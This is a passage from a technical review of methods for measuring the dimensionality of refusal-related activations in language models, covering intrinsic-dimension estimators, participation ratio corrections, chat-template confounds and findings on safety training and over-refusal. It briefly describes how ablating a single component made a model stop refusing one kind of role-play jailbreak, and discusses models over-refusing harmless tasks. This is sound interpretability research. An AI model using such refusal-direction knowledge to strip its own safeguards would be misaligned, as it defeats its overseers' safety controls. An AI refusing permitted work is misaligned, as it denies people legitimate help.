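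Neighbour-based estimates of intrinsic dimension can be far below the participation ratio on curved data and well above it on elongated data, so they are not simply participation ratios corrected for curvature. Levina and Bickel also tested an uncurved cloud of points with five coordinates, each pair having the same correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the participation ratio is 2.5. The neighbour-based estimate stays near 5 until the correlation is very close to 1, because a stretched cloud still fills five dimensions locally.

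The estimates were less clear-cut for images than for the artificial clouds. For 698 pictures of a computer-generated face that varied in lighting and in two viewing angles, the estimate was 4.3. For 481 video frames of a hand rotating along a single path, it was 3.1. Levina and Bickel consider 3.1 reasonable because it takes several basic views to represent all the poses. But that argument counts linear components, and a single angle describes the hand's position in every frame, so the estimate should have been 1.

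### Scale, noise, duplicates and small samples

An estimate of intrinsic dimension depends on how far apart neighbours are, which depends partly on the number of points. Facco and colleagues took 50,000 points on a plane and added a tiny amount of noise in 20 other directions. In subsamples of about 1,000 points, the estimate was 2. With more points, the estimate rose because neighbours were close enough together for the noise to affect the distances between them.

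They recommend repeating the estimate on subsamples of different sizes and looking for a range over which it stays constant. This is hard with the 128 or 200 prompts per group used in refusal experiments, which leave little to subsample. Enlarging the neighbourhood also changes the scale. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026), where "alignment" means similarity between representations rather than safety, the estimated dimension fell steadily as the number of neighbours grew.

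Noise can push the estimate far above the true dimension. In *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2021), Denti, Doimo and colleagues generated 5,000 points on a spiral curve in three dimensions and added random noise. TwoNN gave an estimate of 2.99, although the curve has dimension 1. Their alternative, GRIDE, is less sensitive to small disturbances because it uses the ratio of distances to farther neighbours, such as the fourth and the second.

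The estimators did worse in a test closer to the conditions of language-model research. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) calibrated them on 500 noisy points from spheres of dimension 1 to 8, placed in a 32-dimensional space. TwoNN's estimates were about 2 to 18 times too high, including 18.7 for a true dimension of 1. Such errors are expected when the noise is much larger than the spacing between points. If 500 points lie on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring points are about 0.013 apart on average. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each of 32 coordinates moves two points about 0.4 apart, so the nearest neighbours mostly reflect the noise. The paper marked all its intrinsic-dimension measurements as unreliable and drew no conclusions from them.

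When the true dimension is high, too few samples usually cause the opposite error, an underestimate. Denti and colleagues note that the average ratio under the TwoNN model is $d/(d-1)$. That is 1.11 for ten dimensions and 1.026 for forty, so the estimator has to distinguish between numbers that are all close to 1. Filling a 40-dimensional region evenly would take an impractically large number of points, and with a realistic number, the nearest neighbours are so far away that the density is no longer constant between them. Denti and colleagues advise reading such estimates as lower bounds. Levina and Bickel found the same downward bias in all the methods they compared.

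Duplicate prompts also lower the estimate. Two identical prompts produce identical activations at the same layer and position, so $r_1 = 0$, the ratio is infinite and the maximum-likelihood formula returns a dimension of zero. With three copies, both distances are zero and the ratio is undefined. Near-copies are a greater risk because the formula still returns a nonzero estimate, so the error is easier to miss. Adding two almost identical prompts, each with a ratio of 100, to the five in the example would cut the estimate from 5.9 to 0.7. Leaving out the largest ratios helps if there are only a few such pairs, but a dataset built from templates may contain hundreds. In the Levina–Bickel method, an exact copy gives a local estimate of zero, which slightly lowers an average of local estimates but reduces the pooled estimate to zero.

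*A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (2024) checks its TwoNN results against the maximum-likelihood method, and *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) notes that the two are highly correlated in practice. This agreement is only limited reassurance, because both methods assume constant density within a small neighbourhood and can fail together. Calibration on artificial data is a more independent check, but it has to match the experiment. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), for example, fits its constants separately for each sample size. Levina and Bickel had earlier objected that the bias also depends on how the points are distributed, which researchers don't know for real activations.

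### What the estimators find in language models

In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) applied TwoNN, GRIDE and the Levina–Bickel method to 28 open models answering multiple-choice questions, recording one vector per question at the last token of the prompt. The estimates mostly fell between 5 and 37, far below the number of coordinates in the models' vectors, which ranged from 768 to 4,096. The researchers acknowledge that the estimators are noisy, and the bias in high dimensions means the upper end of the range of estimates could be too low.

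The estimate also changes with depth. Joshi and colleagues found that the dimension of MLP layer outputs rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. In the residual stream, where researchers usually measure refusal, the changes were smoother and often went in one direction. The curve was flatter on science questions from the MMLU benchmark than on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, where the peak was sharp and accuracy jumped as the dimension fell. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* likewise reports a peak in the middle layers of all six models tested.

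Joshi and colleagues suggest, from evidence they describe as correlational, that models compress information just before committing to an answer. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the dimension of the final MLP output. In the Llama family, lower dimension correlated with higher accuracy, but the strength of the correlation varied greatly between datasets, and there was no correlation across all the models that beat the baseline.

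The estimated dimension depends at least as much on which points are measured as on the layer. Joshi and colleagues used one point per prompt. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, instead used every token of a single prompt, so a 1,024-token text gives 1,024 points. They reported typical values of around 10 for tokens within a prompt and around 40 for last tokens across a dataset. When they shuffled the words of a text, the dimension within the prompt rose, whereas earlier work had found that shuffling lowered the dimension across prompts. They also found that texts with a higher dimension were harder for the model to predict, in all four models they tested.

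One dataset can also contain regions with different dimensions. *Less is More* (2025) applied TwoNN locally to the vectors of individual tokens and found that the estimate varied by region. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports participation ratio, TwoNN and Levina–Bickel estimates for ten groups of activations from a model doing arithmetic. Each group had a low dimension, but pooling them noticeably raised the participation ratio. Harmful prompts about different subjects could produce the same pattern. A high participation ratio for the pooled prompts would then reflect the number of subjects, and the variation within each might still be low-dimensional.

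### Harmful prompts and refusal

Only two studies appear to have applied these methods to harmful prompts. Both are about detecting malicious or adversarial prompts, and neither measures the dimension of refusal.

Viswanathan and colleagues ran prompts through the pre-trained Llama 3 8B, used GRIDE to estimate the dimension of each prompt's token cloud at every layer, and trained a linear classifier on the estimates to separate malicious prompts from benign ones. On three datasets of prompts 500 to 1,000 tokens long, it classified 94%, 92% and 90% of the prompts correctly. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, classified 64%, 53% and 80% correctly on the same data. A classifier based on the uncertainty of the model's predictions did better than the dimension-based one on two datasets and much worse on the third.

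These results show that a list of dimensions can help sort the prompts in these datasets, but they don't show that harmfulness causes the difference. In one dataset, the benign examples came from the Pile, a general collection of text, so the classifier may have learned to tell ordinary documents from instructions addressed to a chatbot. Accuracy also dropped on shorter prompts, to 79%, 60% and 89% at 100 to 200 tokens, and many real requests are shorter still. The researchers did not examine whether the model refused any prompts, because the test was meant to flag them before the model replied.

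Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CURVALID*, report a much larger contrast, with an average local dimension of 19.5 for adversarial prompts and 3.5 for benign ones. They estimated the dimension from distances between vectors in a small separate network, not a chat model, which they had trained to tell four benign datasets apart. This training arranged the vectors for benign prompts by dataset but included no adversarial prompts, so the contrast may measure unfamiliarity more than harm. The formula as printed also multiplies the usual moment estimate by the number of neighbours, which makes the difference between the groups more trustworthy than either value. A detector that combined the local dimension with a measure of curvature classified 99.2% of the test prompts correctly.

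When they treated each word as a point, the average local dimension was around 10 for most datasets, benign and adversarial alike, because the nearest neighbours were mostly punctuation and common words such as articles. A single global estimate for each prompt did not separate benign from adversarial prompts either, and its correlation with prompt length was 0.92. Length could also have contributed to the accuracy that Viswanathan and colleagues report, since their main test allowed prompts to differ by up to 500 tokens. Length is unlikely to explain all of it, because their classifier still reached 79% and 89% on two datasets when all the prompts were between 100 and 200 tokens long.

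Published estimates of the dimension of refusal itself are generally spectral. For example, *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) reports the effective rank of the changes that alignment training makes to activations. Effective rank is calculated from singular values, so it can't be compared directly with the dimensions of 5 to 37 that Joshi and colleagues found.

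A neighbour-based estimate would also miss the refusal direction. If harmful and harmless prompts form two well-separated clouds, every point's nearest neighbours are in its own cloud, so moving the clouds further apart changes none of the distance ratios, however strongly the gap between them controls refusal. The estimate would also miss a direction shared by every row of a contrast matrix, because adding one vector to every row leaves the distances between rows unchanged. An intrinsic dimension of 12 for such a matrix would describe how the differences vary from one pair of prompts to another, but not whether they share a strong refusal direction.

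## Building the activation matrix and correcting the estimate

The measures described so far all start from a matrix of activations. To build one, a researcher has to choose the prompts, the token position, the layer and which mean to subtract, and decide whether to put harmful and harmless prompts in the same matrix. Two defensible sets of choices can give participation ratios of 100 and 1.55 for the same activations.

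### Prompts

Arditi and colleagues took harmful prompts from four public test sets, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Later papers often use similar sources. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, uses 450 prompts each from AdvBench and Alpaca. But two such collections can differ in more than harmfulness. If one consists mostly of commands and the other includes many questions, the difference of means also contains whatever separates commands from questions, and adding more prompts from the same collections won't remove it.

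Matched prompts reduce this problem. In *RAS*, a method for scoring how far variants of a model have lost their tendency to refuse, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used harmful prompts with a similar structure to the harmless ones. To test how much the exact prompts matter, they computed the refusal direction for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from five separate sets, each with 11 harmful and 11 harmless prompts. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average over the ten pairs of sets was 0.939 and the lowest was 0.888. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude.

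Eleven prompts may be enough to estimate a direction, since the average of 11 activations can be fairly accurate even when the activations vary in hundreds of directions. They are far too few to estimate a dimension, because 11 activations span at most 10 dimensions once centred.

The mix of topics also affects the estimate. If 150 of 200 harmful prompts are about hacking, the covariance matrix mostly describes hacking. Chun and colleagues' corrected participation ratio allows a weight for each data point. They suggest using the inverse of its category's frequency, so that rare categories count as much as common ones.

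Researchers who sort prompts by the model's reply also need a rule for recognising a refusal. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any of ten phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't". This rule takes little compute, but it would mislabel a reply that begins "I can't wait to help". Wrong labels move the two means closer together. If 10% of each group belongs in the other, the difference of means shrinks to 80% of the length it would have with correct labels.

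### Token position and layer

Arditi and colleagues considered every template token after the user's instruction, and *COSMIC* (2025), a method for finding refusal directions, considers the last five. Activations at these positions carry less of the prompt's particular content. Every prompt also has the same token at a given template position, which avoids the variance unrelated to refusal that arises when one instruction ends with a question mark and another with a noun.

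These template tokens also affect whether the model refuses. When Zhao and colleagues left them out, Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate on AdvBench prompts fell from 96.0% to 58.9%, and Qwen2 7B Instruct's fell from 98.0% to 81.3%. A matrix built from the last token of the instruction may therefore hold activations from before refusal is determined. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness directions, taken at the end of the instruction, varied more between kinds of harm than the refusal directions, taken at the end of the template. This suggests that harmful prompts on mixed topics would spread over more directions at the end of the instruction, although the finding comes from comparing directions, not measuring dimension.

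There is less agreement about which layers to use. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* uses layers at 36%, 62.5% and 75% of the model's depth. Huang and colleagues chose a range by hand for each model, such as layers 22 to 30 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for a large, stable gap between harmful and harmless prompts, and reasoned that early layers may mostly encode wording and grammar, while the final step of predicting a word may distort the last ones. Choosing layers by the size of the gap is sensible for finding a direction, but it biases measurements of dimension because a large gap lowers the participation ratio of a matrix that contains both groups.

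An average over layers can also hide large differences between them. When Nakamura measured how alignment training changed Qwen 2.5 7B, the number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance was 5 at layer 13, 19 at layer 18 and 49 at layer 24. The average over all layers was 15.7.

### Pooling and centring

Suppose activations have 100 dimensions, and harmful and harmless prompts form two clouds, each with variance 1 in every direction. Their means are 40 apart. Within either cloud, all 100 eigenvalues of the covariance matrix equal 1, so the participation ratio is 100.

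Now pool equal numbers from both clouds and subtract the overall mean. Each cloud's mean is 20 from the centre, which adds $20^2 = 400$ to the variance along the line between them. The eigenvalues are 401 once and 1 ninety-nine times, so

$$\text{PR} = \frac{(401 + 99)^2}{401^2 + 99} = \frac{250{,}000}{160{,}900} \approx 1.55.$$

Both numbers are correct. The pooled value of 1.55 mostly reflects the gap between the two groups, while the value of 100 describes how prompts of one kind differ from each other. It would therefore be a mistake to report 1.55 as the dimension of harmful activations.

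Much smaller gaps also have a large effect. The pooled participation ratio is 3.9 when the means are 20 apart and about 20 when they are 10 apart, even though two points in the same cloud are typically 14 apart. The ratio also depends on the proportion of harmful prompts. If a tenth of the pooled prompts are harmful, a gap of 40 gives a participation ratio of 2.8.

The gap barely affects neighbour-based estimates, because points in different clouds are typically about 42 apart and so are not each other's nearest neighbours. With a few hundred points, an estimator such as TwoNN would probably give a value well below 100 whether or not the clouds were pooled.

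A contrast matrix, which holds the differences between the activations of paired prompts, gives two more possibilities. If the prompts are paired at random, the differences have variance 2 in every direction and a mean of length 40. The table shows what each matrix would give with unlimited data.

| Matrix | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| Harmful prompts only, centred | 100 |
| Both groups, centred on the overall mean | 1.55 |
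| Both groups, each centred on its own mean | 100 |
| Contrast matrix, not centred | 1.26 |
| Contrast matrix, centred | 100 |

Centring also matters for a single group, because its mean may be far from zero. If the harmful cloud's mean were 100 from the origin, the participation ratio without centring would be 1.02, and the one large component would point from the origin to the cloud. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* avoids counting this offset by treating a refusal subspace as affine, meaning a flat region that need not pass through the origin. Under this convention, which centred measures follow, a line that misses the origin is still one-dimensional. Uncentred measures would count its offset as a second direction.

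"Centred" can refer to two operations. The usual one subtracts each coordinate's average over all prompts. Chun and colleagues call the result task dimensionality and recommend it for questions about how a system represents a set of inputs. The other subtracts from each activation the average of its own coordinates, which they recommend for studying how neurons vary together. This second operation is poorly suited to questions about refusal because, in a language model, it would leave any shared offset in place, except for the part along the direction in which all coordinates are equal.

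### The chat template as a confound

A researcher can measure what alignment training changed in a model by running the same prompts through it before and after training and subtracting the activations. But a chat model takes each request inside a chat template, with markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends, while a base model normally takes plain text. If each model receives its usual format, the difference in activations mixes the effect of training with the effect of the markers.

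Nakamura separated the two by recording both versions of three models with and without the template. There were 200 harmful prompts and 200 harmless control prompts, and all activations came from the last token of the prompt. Write $A$ for the aligned model's activation and $B$ for the base model's. The four comparisons are:

$$\begin{aligned}
M_{\text{naive}} &= A(\text{chat}) - B(\text{plain}) \\
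M_{\text{template}} &= A(\text{chat}) - B(\text{chat}) \\
M_{\text{aligned}} &= A(\text{chat}) - A(\text{plain}) \\
M_{\text{DiD}} &= M_{\text{template}} - \text{average of } M_{\text{template}} \text{ over the control prompts}
\end{aligned}$$

DiD stands for difference in differences, a method economists use to separate the effect of a policy from changes that would have happened anyway. Here it removes the effects of alignment training that harmful and harmless prompts share.

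Nakamura's "effective rank" is the variance-threshold rank at 95%, averaged over layers and computed without centring unless stated otherwise. The paper gives most results as shares of the model's width, which are converted below to numbers of components.

| Comparison | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 46 | 34 | 34 |
| Matched template | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Template shift in the aligned model | 54 | 60 | 40 |
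| Difference in differences | 41 | 43 | 59 |
| Matched template, centred | 78 | 76 | 80 |

Matching the template lowered the measured rank by a factor of 3.9 for Llama, 2.0 for Gemma and 2.2 for Qwen. After matching, 12 to 17 components held 95% of the variance. The naive comparison greatly overstated the number of directions in which alignment training changed the activations. It also made Llama look more diffuse than Gemma, but Gemma is more diffuse in the matched comparison.

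Centring raised the rank again, to between 76 and 80, so most of the apparent concentration came from one shift common to all the harmful prompts. The remaining changes were spread much more widely. The difference-in-differences values lie between the uncentred and centred values because this comparison subtracts the average for the control prompts, which is only part of the average for the harmful ones.

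The size of the common shift also complicates Nakamura's explanation of the drop, which is that matching the template removes variation due to formatting. An unfamiliar template might push all of the base model's activations in roughly the same direction, adding a common vector to every row. A larger common vector lowers an uncentred rank even if the variation around it stays the same. Centred ranks for both the naive and matched comparisons would help distinguish these explanations, but Nakamura reports them only for the matched one.

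*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) provides some evidence for this possibility. It found that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when prompted in chat format. A matched template gives both models the same text, but the base model has not learned what the template's markers mean.

The alternative is to leave the template out for both base and chat models. *LLM DNA* (2025) traces which models descend from which by comparing their outputs, and its accuracy rose by 1–3% when chat models received plain prompts as base models do. But plain prompts have a drawback for studying refusal, because Zhao and colleagues found that chat models refuse less without the final template tokens. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026), which scores how closely a model's preferences follow a reference ordering, tested both formats on Qwen2.5.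 The chat version scored higher than the base version in either format, but the template greatly increased the margins of the 3B and 7B chat models.

It is safest to record all four combinations of model and format. *As a Language Model* (2026) uses this design to separate the effects of the weights and the format on how models refer to themselves. If a conclusion about refusal changes with the format, it should be reported together with the format used.

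### Recovering the refusal direction

Nakamura compared the strongest direction in each matrix with the refusal direction, which is the difference of means within the aligned model. With the naive matrix, the cosine similarity was 0.32 for Llama, 0.37 for Gemma and 0.18 for Qwen. Matching the template corrected the rank but changed these similarities by about 0.02 at most. The difference-in-differences matrix raised them to 0.77, 0.86 and 0.50.

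For example, suppose alignment training moves the activation for every prompt by 20 along a first axis, and moves harmful prompts by a further 5 along a second axis, which is the refusal direction. In the matched comparison, every harmful prompt has the difference (20, 5), whose cosine similarity to the refusal direction is $5/\sqrt{425}$, or 0.24. Subtracting the control prompts' difference of (20, 0) leaves (0, 5), which has a similarity of 1.

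The agreement is less independent than it looks. Averaging the rows of the difference-in-differences matrix gives

$$\left(\bar A_{\text{harmful}} - \bar A_{\text{control}}\right) - \left(\bar B_{\text{harmful}} - \bar B_{\text{control}}\right) = r_{\text{aligned}} - r_{\text{base}}.$$

The first term is the refusal direction that Nakamura uses for comparison. The second is the same difference of means in the base model. The strongest direction in an uncentred matrix tends to lie close to its average row, so one would expect a high similarity whenever the base model's difference is small. The result confirms that the earlier matrices included a shift shared with harmless prompts, but it is weaker evidence that two separate methods have found the same thing.

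Qwen's lower value of 0.50 fits this reading. Its base model may already separate harmful from harmless prompts strongly, or the variation between prompts may be large compared with the average row. The similarity also varied by layer, with a maximum of 0.80. Nakamura then used ablation to test whether the directions affect refusal, which neither the rank nor the cosine measures.

### How the number of prompts limits the result

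With 200 prompts, the number of components cannot exceed 200, or 199 after centring, however wide the model is. A centred rank of 78 is under 2% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, but 39% of the 199 possible with this data. A matrix of pure noise with the same shape would need about 185 components to explain 95% of its variance, so the activation matrix does have structure, but much less than one would infer from the 2% figure.

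Nakamura checked how sample size affects the uncentred rank at one middle layer. In Llama, the rank was 9 with 50 prompts, 16 with 100 and 17 with 200. In Gemma, it was 12, 22 and 24. The rank rises little between 100 and 200 prompts, which suggests that 200 are nearly enough for this measure at these layers. The same check would be more informative for the centred rank, which is several times higher.

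The participation ratio has the same problem in a smoother form. For centred data it can be written in terms of dot products between prompts instead of eigenvalues:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i |x_i|^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \sum_j (x_i \cdot x_j)^2},$$

where $x_i$ is the activation for prompt $i$. The denominator measures how much the activations overlap, and it includes each activation's overlap with itself.

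Take 200 random points in 4,096 dimensions, each coordinate an independent Gaussian number with variance 1. The true participation ratio is 4,096. For two different points, the squared dot product averages 4,096. For a point with itself, it is about $4{,}096^2$, or 16.8 million. There are 39,800 terms of the small kind and only 200 of the large kind, but the 200 make up 95% of the denominator. In general, with $n$ points in $d$ dimensions,

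$$\text{PR} \approx \frac{n^2 d^2}{n d^2 + n^2 d} = \frac{nd}{n+d},$$

which comes to 191. A researcher might take this for a sharp reduction from 4,096 dimensions, when the data have no structure at all and the result mostly reflects the number of prompts.

Chun and colleagues derived a more general law for data that do have structure. If a researcher sees only some of the inputs and only some of the neurons, the reciprocal of the measured participation ratio is roughly the sum of the reciprocals of the number of inputs, the number of neurons and the true value. Someone who studies an open language model sees every coordinate, so the term for neurons drops out:

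$$\frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{true}}}.$$

The law assumes activations of similar length and a true value that is not too small.

| True value | 50 prompts | 128 prompts | 200 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 33 | 56 | 67 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 113 | 167 | 500 |

Estimates from small samples are fairly accurate for low participation ratios but far too low for high ones. With 50 prompts, true values of 100 and 1,000 give estimates of 33 and 48. Unequal group sizes can also create a false difference. If harmful and harmless prompts both had a true participation ratio of 100, a study with 128 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts would give estimates of 56 and 91, which could be misread as evidence that harmful prompts use fewer directions.

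### The corrected participation ratio

Solving the law for the true value works badly when the measured value is close to the number of prompts, because a small change in the measured value then greatly changes the estimate. With 200 prompts, a measured ratio of 189 gives an estimate of about 3,400, and 192 gives 4,800.

Chun and colleagues instead remove the terms that cause the bias. If the true mean is zero, the corrected formula is

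$$\text{PR}_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\text{average of } |x_i|^2 |x_j|^2 \text{ over pairs } i \neq j}{\text{average of } (x_i \cdot x_j)^2 \text{ over pairs } i \neq j}.$$

For the random points, the numerator is about $4{,}096^2$ and the denominator about 4,096, so the result is about 4,096, as it should be.

In practice, the true mean is not zero. Subtracting the sample mean reintroduces bias, because that mean is computed from every prompt and so makes the rows dependent on each other. The full estimator therefore starts from uncentred activations. It expands the centred formula into several averages and computes each one over distinct prompts, up to four at a time, so it needs at least four prompts. The averages in the numerator and denominator are then unbiased. Their ratio still has a small bias, which Chun and colleagues found to be negligible except in very small samples.

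They also have a version that corrects for seeing only some of the neurons, which brain researchers need. For a language model, correcting for the limited number of prompts should be enough, and they confirmed this on the base version of Llama 3. They took the last-token activation for 483 sentences in each of nine languages and recalculated the participation ratio on smaller and smaller subsets. The ordinary estimate fell as they removed sentences. Correcting only for neurons made almost no difference, while correcting only for prompts worked as well as correcting for both. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was far too low at every layer but still showed the overall rise towards the middle layers and the fall after them, so an uncorrected study can show how the participation ratio changes across layers even when its values are wrong.

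The correction assumes that the prompts are independent draws, which near-copies are not. Suppose the 200 random points were 100 points, each included twice. The dot product of a point with its copy is as large as its dot product with itself, but the correction leaves it in because the two copies have different indices. The corrected estimate then drops from 4,096 to about 190. Researchers should therefore remove near-copies before applying the correction.

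The correction also applies only to the participation ratio. Variance-threshold rank, including Nakamura's counts, depends on individual eigenvalues and not just on these averages. A researcher using variance-threshold rank can compare results from equal numbers of prompts and show how the rank changes with the number of prompts.

### Controls

Randomly shuffling the labels "harmful" and "harmless" and repeating the analysis is a good control for the refusal direction, but a poor one for participation ratio. In the two-cloud example with 128 prompts in each group, shuffling reduces the difference of means from 40 to about 2.8. The participation ratio of the pooled matrix stays at exactly 1.55, because the matrix doesn't use the labels. For the uncentred contrast matrix, random pairs give 1.55 instead of 1.26, which is too small a difference to be convincing. Swapping the labels only within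 pairs doesn't change the ratio at all, because it reverses the sign of some rows and leaves every singular value unchanged. The statistic to compare with shuffled data is the length of the mean difference, or how well the direction separates prompts that weren't used to compute it.

Repeating the analysis on different prompts shows how much the result depends on the sample. Nakamura used the bootstrap, drawing 200 prompts with replacement from the original 200, and repeated this 200 times per layer. The ranks usually varied by only one or two components between draws. But each draw contains only about 63% of the original prompts, some of them several times, and this lowers the rank. At layer 24 of Qwen, the full sample gave 49 components, while 95% of the bootstrap values lay between 34 and 38. At eight of the nine layers reported, the full-sample value fell outside the 95% range for that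 layer. These ranges show that the measure is stable under resampling, but they can't serve as margins of error around the original estimates.

Drawing prompts without replacement avoids the duplicates. Huang and colleagues drew subsets from pools of 200 prompts, 1,000 times for each size, to see how precisely they could measure average alignment with a fixed refusal direction. Increasing the subset size from one prompt to 11 cut the standard deviation from 0.062 to 0.018 for direct harmful requests. For jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past the model's refusal, it fell from 0.147 to 0.042, so jailbreak prompts require a larger sample for the same precision. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* repeated its main tests on two non-overlapping samples of 100 Alpaca prompts, and the results largely agreed. Separate samples provide a stricter test than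 overlapping ones, and researchers could check a participation ratio the same way.

A low rank might be typical of any difference that a language model represents clearly. Nakamura tested this by applying the template-matched comparison to English against French and to questions against statements. In Llama, these comparisons needed about 32 to 35 components to explain 95% of the variance, compared with 12 for harmful prompts. In Gemma, they needed about 31 to 37, compared with 17. The change on harmful prompts was more concentrated, by a factor of 1.9 to 2.7, but all of these ranks were around 1% of the model's width or less. A rank of a few dozen is therefore weak evidence of anything specific to refusal.

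The harmless control prompts are an even closer comparison because they went through the same pair of models. Their rank was about 24 in Llama and 34 in Gemma, twice the value for harmful prompts. In Qwen it was 18, compared with 16 for harmful prompts, so the change on harmful prompts was hardly more concentrated than the change on harmless ones.

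## What measurements of refusal activations have found

Researchers who study refusal activations rarely report a participation ratio. Most of their evidence comes from the variance-threshold rank and the cosine similarity between refusal directions. One can convert a set of cosines into a count of dimensions, though a cosine is not itself such a count.

### How safety training shifts activations

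Pan and colleagues fitted their linear map between activations before and after safety training separately at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the first token of the reply. Their training set had 1,300 harmful prompts, many of them jailbreaks, and 1,300 harmless ones. With its constant term $b$, the map is

$$x_{\text{after}} \approx W x_{\text{before}} + b.$$

Their "effective rank" is the variance-threshold rank of $W - I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

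With supervised training, the rank was 1 at every threshold in the first ten layers. It then rose to a peak near layer 20 and fell back to 1 at the last layer. In a second run, which used DPO, the rank was still rising at the last layer.

The rank describes only the part of the shift that differs between prompts, so it is closer to a centred measure than to an uncentred one. A rank of 1 therefore does not mean that training moved every activation by the same vector, since the term $b$ would absorb that shift and leave $W = I$. The early layers could also have a rank of 1 because training barely changed them, and Pan and colleagues conclude that training added no new directions there. The fit uses only 2,600 prompts for 4,096 coordinates, so many matrices $W$ match the activations equally well, and the rank depends partly on which one the fitting method returns.

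The training target may explain the supervised run's rank of 1 at the last layer. The main text describes this run as training to refuse, but according to the appendix the model learned to label prompts as safe or unsafe, and a single direction is enough to separate two labels. The DPO run used full written answers, and Pan and colleagues suggest that these more varied outputs explain its higher rank.

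In the later layers, the strongest component of the shift accurately predicted whether the model would refuse. The smaller components had more specific roles, which the researchers interpreted by tracing each component's activity back to the words of the prompt. In one example at layer 14, the strongest component responded to harmful subject matter, the second to words such as "fictional" and "hypothetical", and the fifth to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks. The fictional-framing component worked against refusal, with an influence of −0.108 on the main refusal component at layer 25, compared with +0.517 for the harmful-subject component.

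The sixth component responded when a prompt combined an imagined scenario with a demand for a cheerful, compliant opening. Removing it made the model stop refusing jailbreaks of that type, but the model still refused other types. Researchers who examined only the strongest component would not have found this effect.

Many other components also predicted refusal. At each layer, the best of the first 100 did so almost as accurately as the difference of means, although all of them were nearly perpendicular to it. Pan and colleagues take this as a hint that refusal occupies a subspace. But the best of 100 candidates tends to score well partly by luck, and a direction can predict refusal without helping to produce it.

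### Over-refusal and harmful-prompt refusal

A model over-refuses when it declines a harmless task, such as translating an alarming sentence, because the content looks dangerous. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared such refusals with refusals of harmful prompts in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used five tasks, including translation and sentiment analysis, and recorded the activation at the final token of each prompt that the model refused. They measured the variance-threshold rank at 80%.

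Over-refusals needed more components than harmful-prompt refusals throughout the middle layers. The paper plots the component counts but doesn't print them. It lists 48 over-refusals and a total of 75 harmful-prompt refusals, though the counts for the separate tasks add up to 104. Sample size probably doesn't explain the gap, because smaller groups tend to have a lower rank and there were fewer over-refusals.

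The prompts are a more likely explanation. Every row of each matrix represents a refused prompt, so centring removes whatever the refusals have in common. In the artificial model with 501 coordinates, coordinate 1 would be constant across the rows and so have no variance. The 80% count therefore describes how refused prompts differ from one another, and much of that difference comes from the task. Maskey and colleagues used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for tight, distant clusters, to measure how well groups separate. The score peaked at 0.45 for the five tasks but at only 0.17 for refused and answered prompts within a task.

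All 48 over-refusals came from sentiment analysis and translation, while the harmful-prompt refusals came from all five tasks. Large gaps between task clusters concentrate variance in a few components, which could lower the count for harmful prompts even if the refusals were no simpler. A linear classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly at the first layer, and the researchers acknowledge that this may reflect differences in wording.

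In a second analysis, Maskey and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each of twelve tasks and measured how much of the resulting set one direction could capture. If the results are shares of the squared singular values, their reciprocals are stable ranks.

| Model | Over-refusal: share (stable rank) | Harmful prompts: share (stable rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9% (2.1) | 79.7% (1.3) |
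| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.6% (1.3) | 78.9% (1.3) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67.3% (1.5) | 73.5% (1.4) |

The researchers report that over-refusal is clearly less concentrated only in Llama, and that the results for the other two models are weaker but in the same direction.

Noise could account for part of the Llama gap. Over-refused prompts lie close to answered prompts from the same task, so the difference between their means is small, and five of the six tasks that produced more than a handful of over-refusals had fewer than 20. Suppose all six tasks share the same direction, the true difference has length 2, and each task supplies 15 refusals with variance 1 in each of 100 coordinates. The error in each mean then has a squared length of about 6.7, compared with 4 for the true difference. The estimated directions for two tasks would typically have a cosine similarity of $4/10.7$, or 0.37, and the best single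 direction would capture about 48% of the set.

### Eleven categories of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* repeats its estimates on fresh samples to show how much of the disagreement between directions is noise. Its eleven categories of prompts range from hate speech and help with crimes to incomplete questions, requests the model can't carry out, and requests that treat the model as a person. Each category's direction is the difference between the mean activations for 32 prompts in that category and 32 benign prompts.

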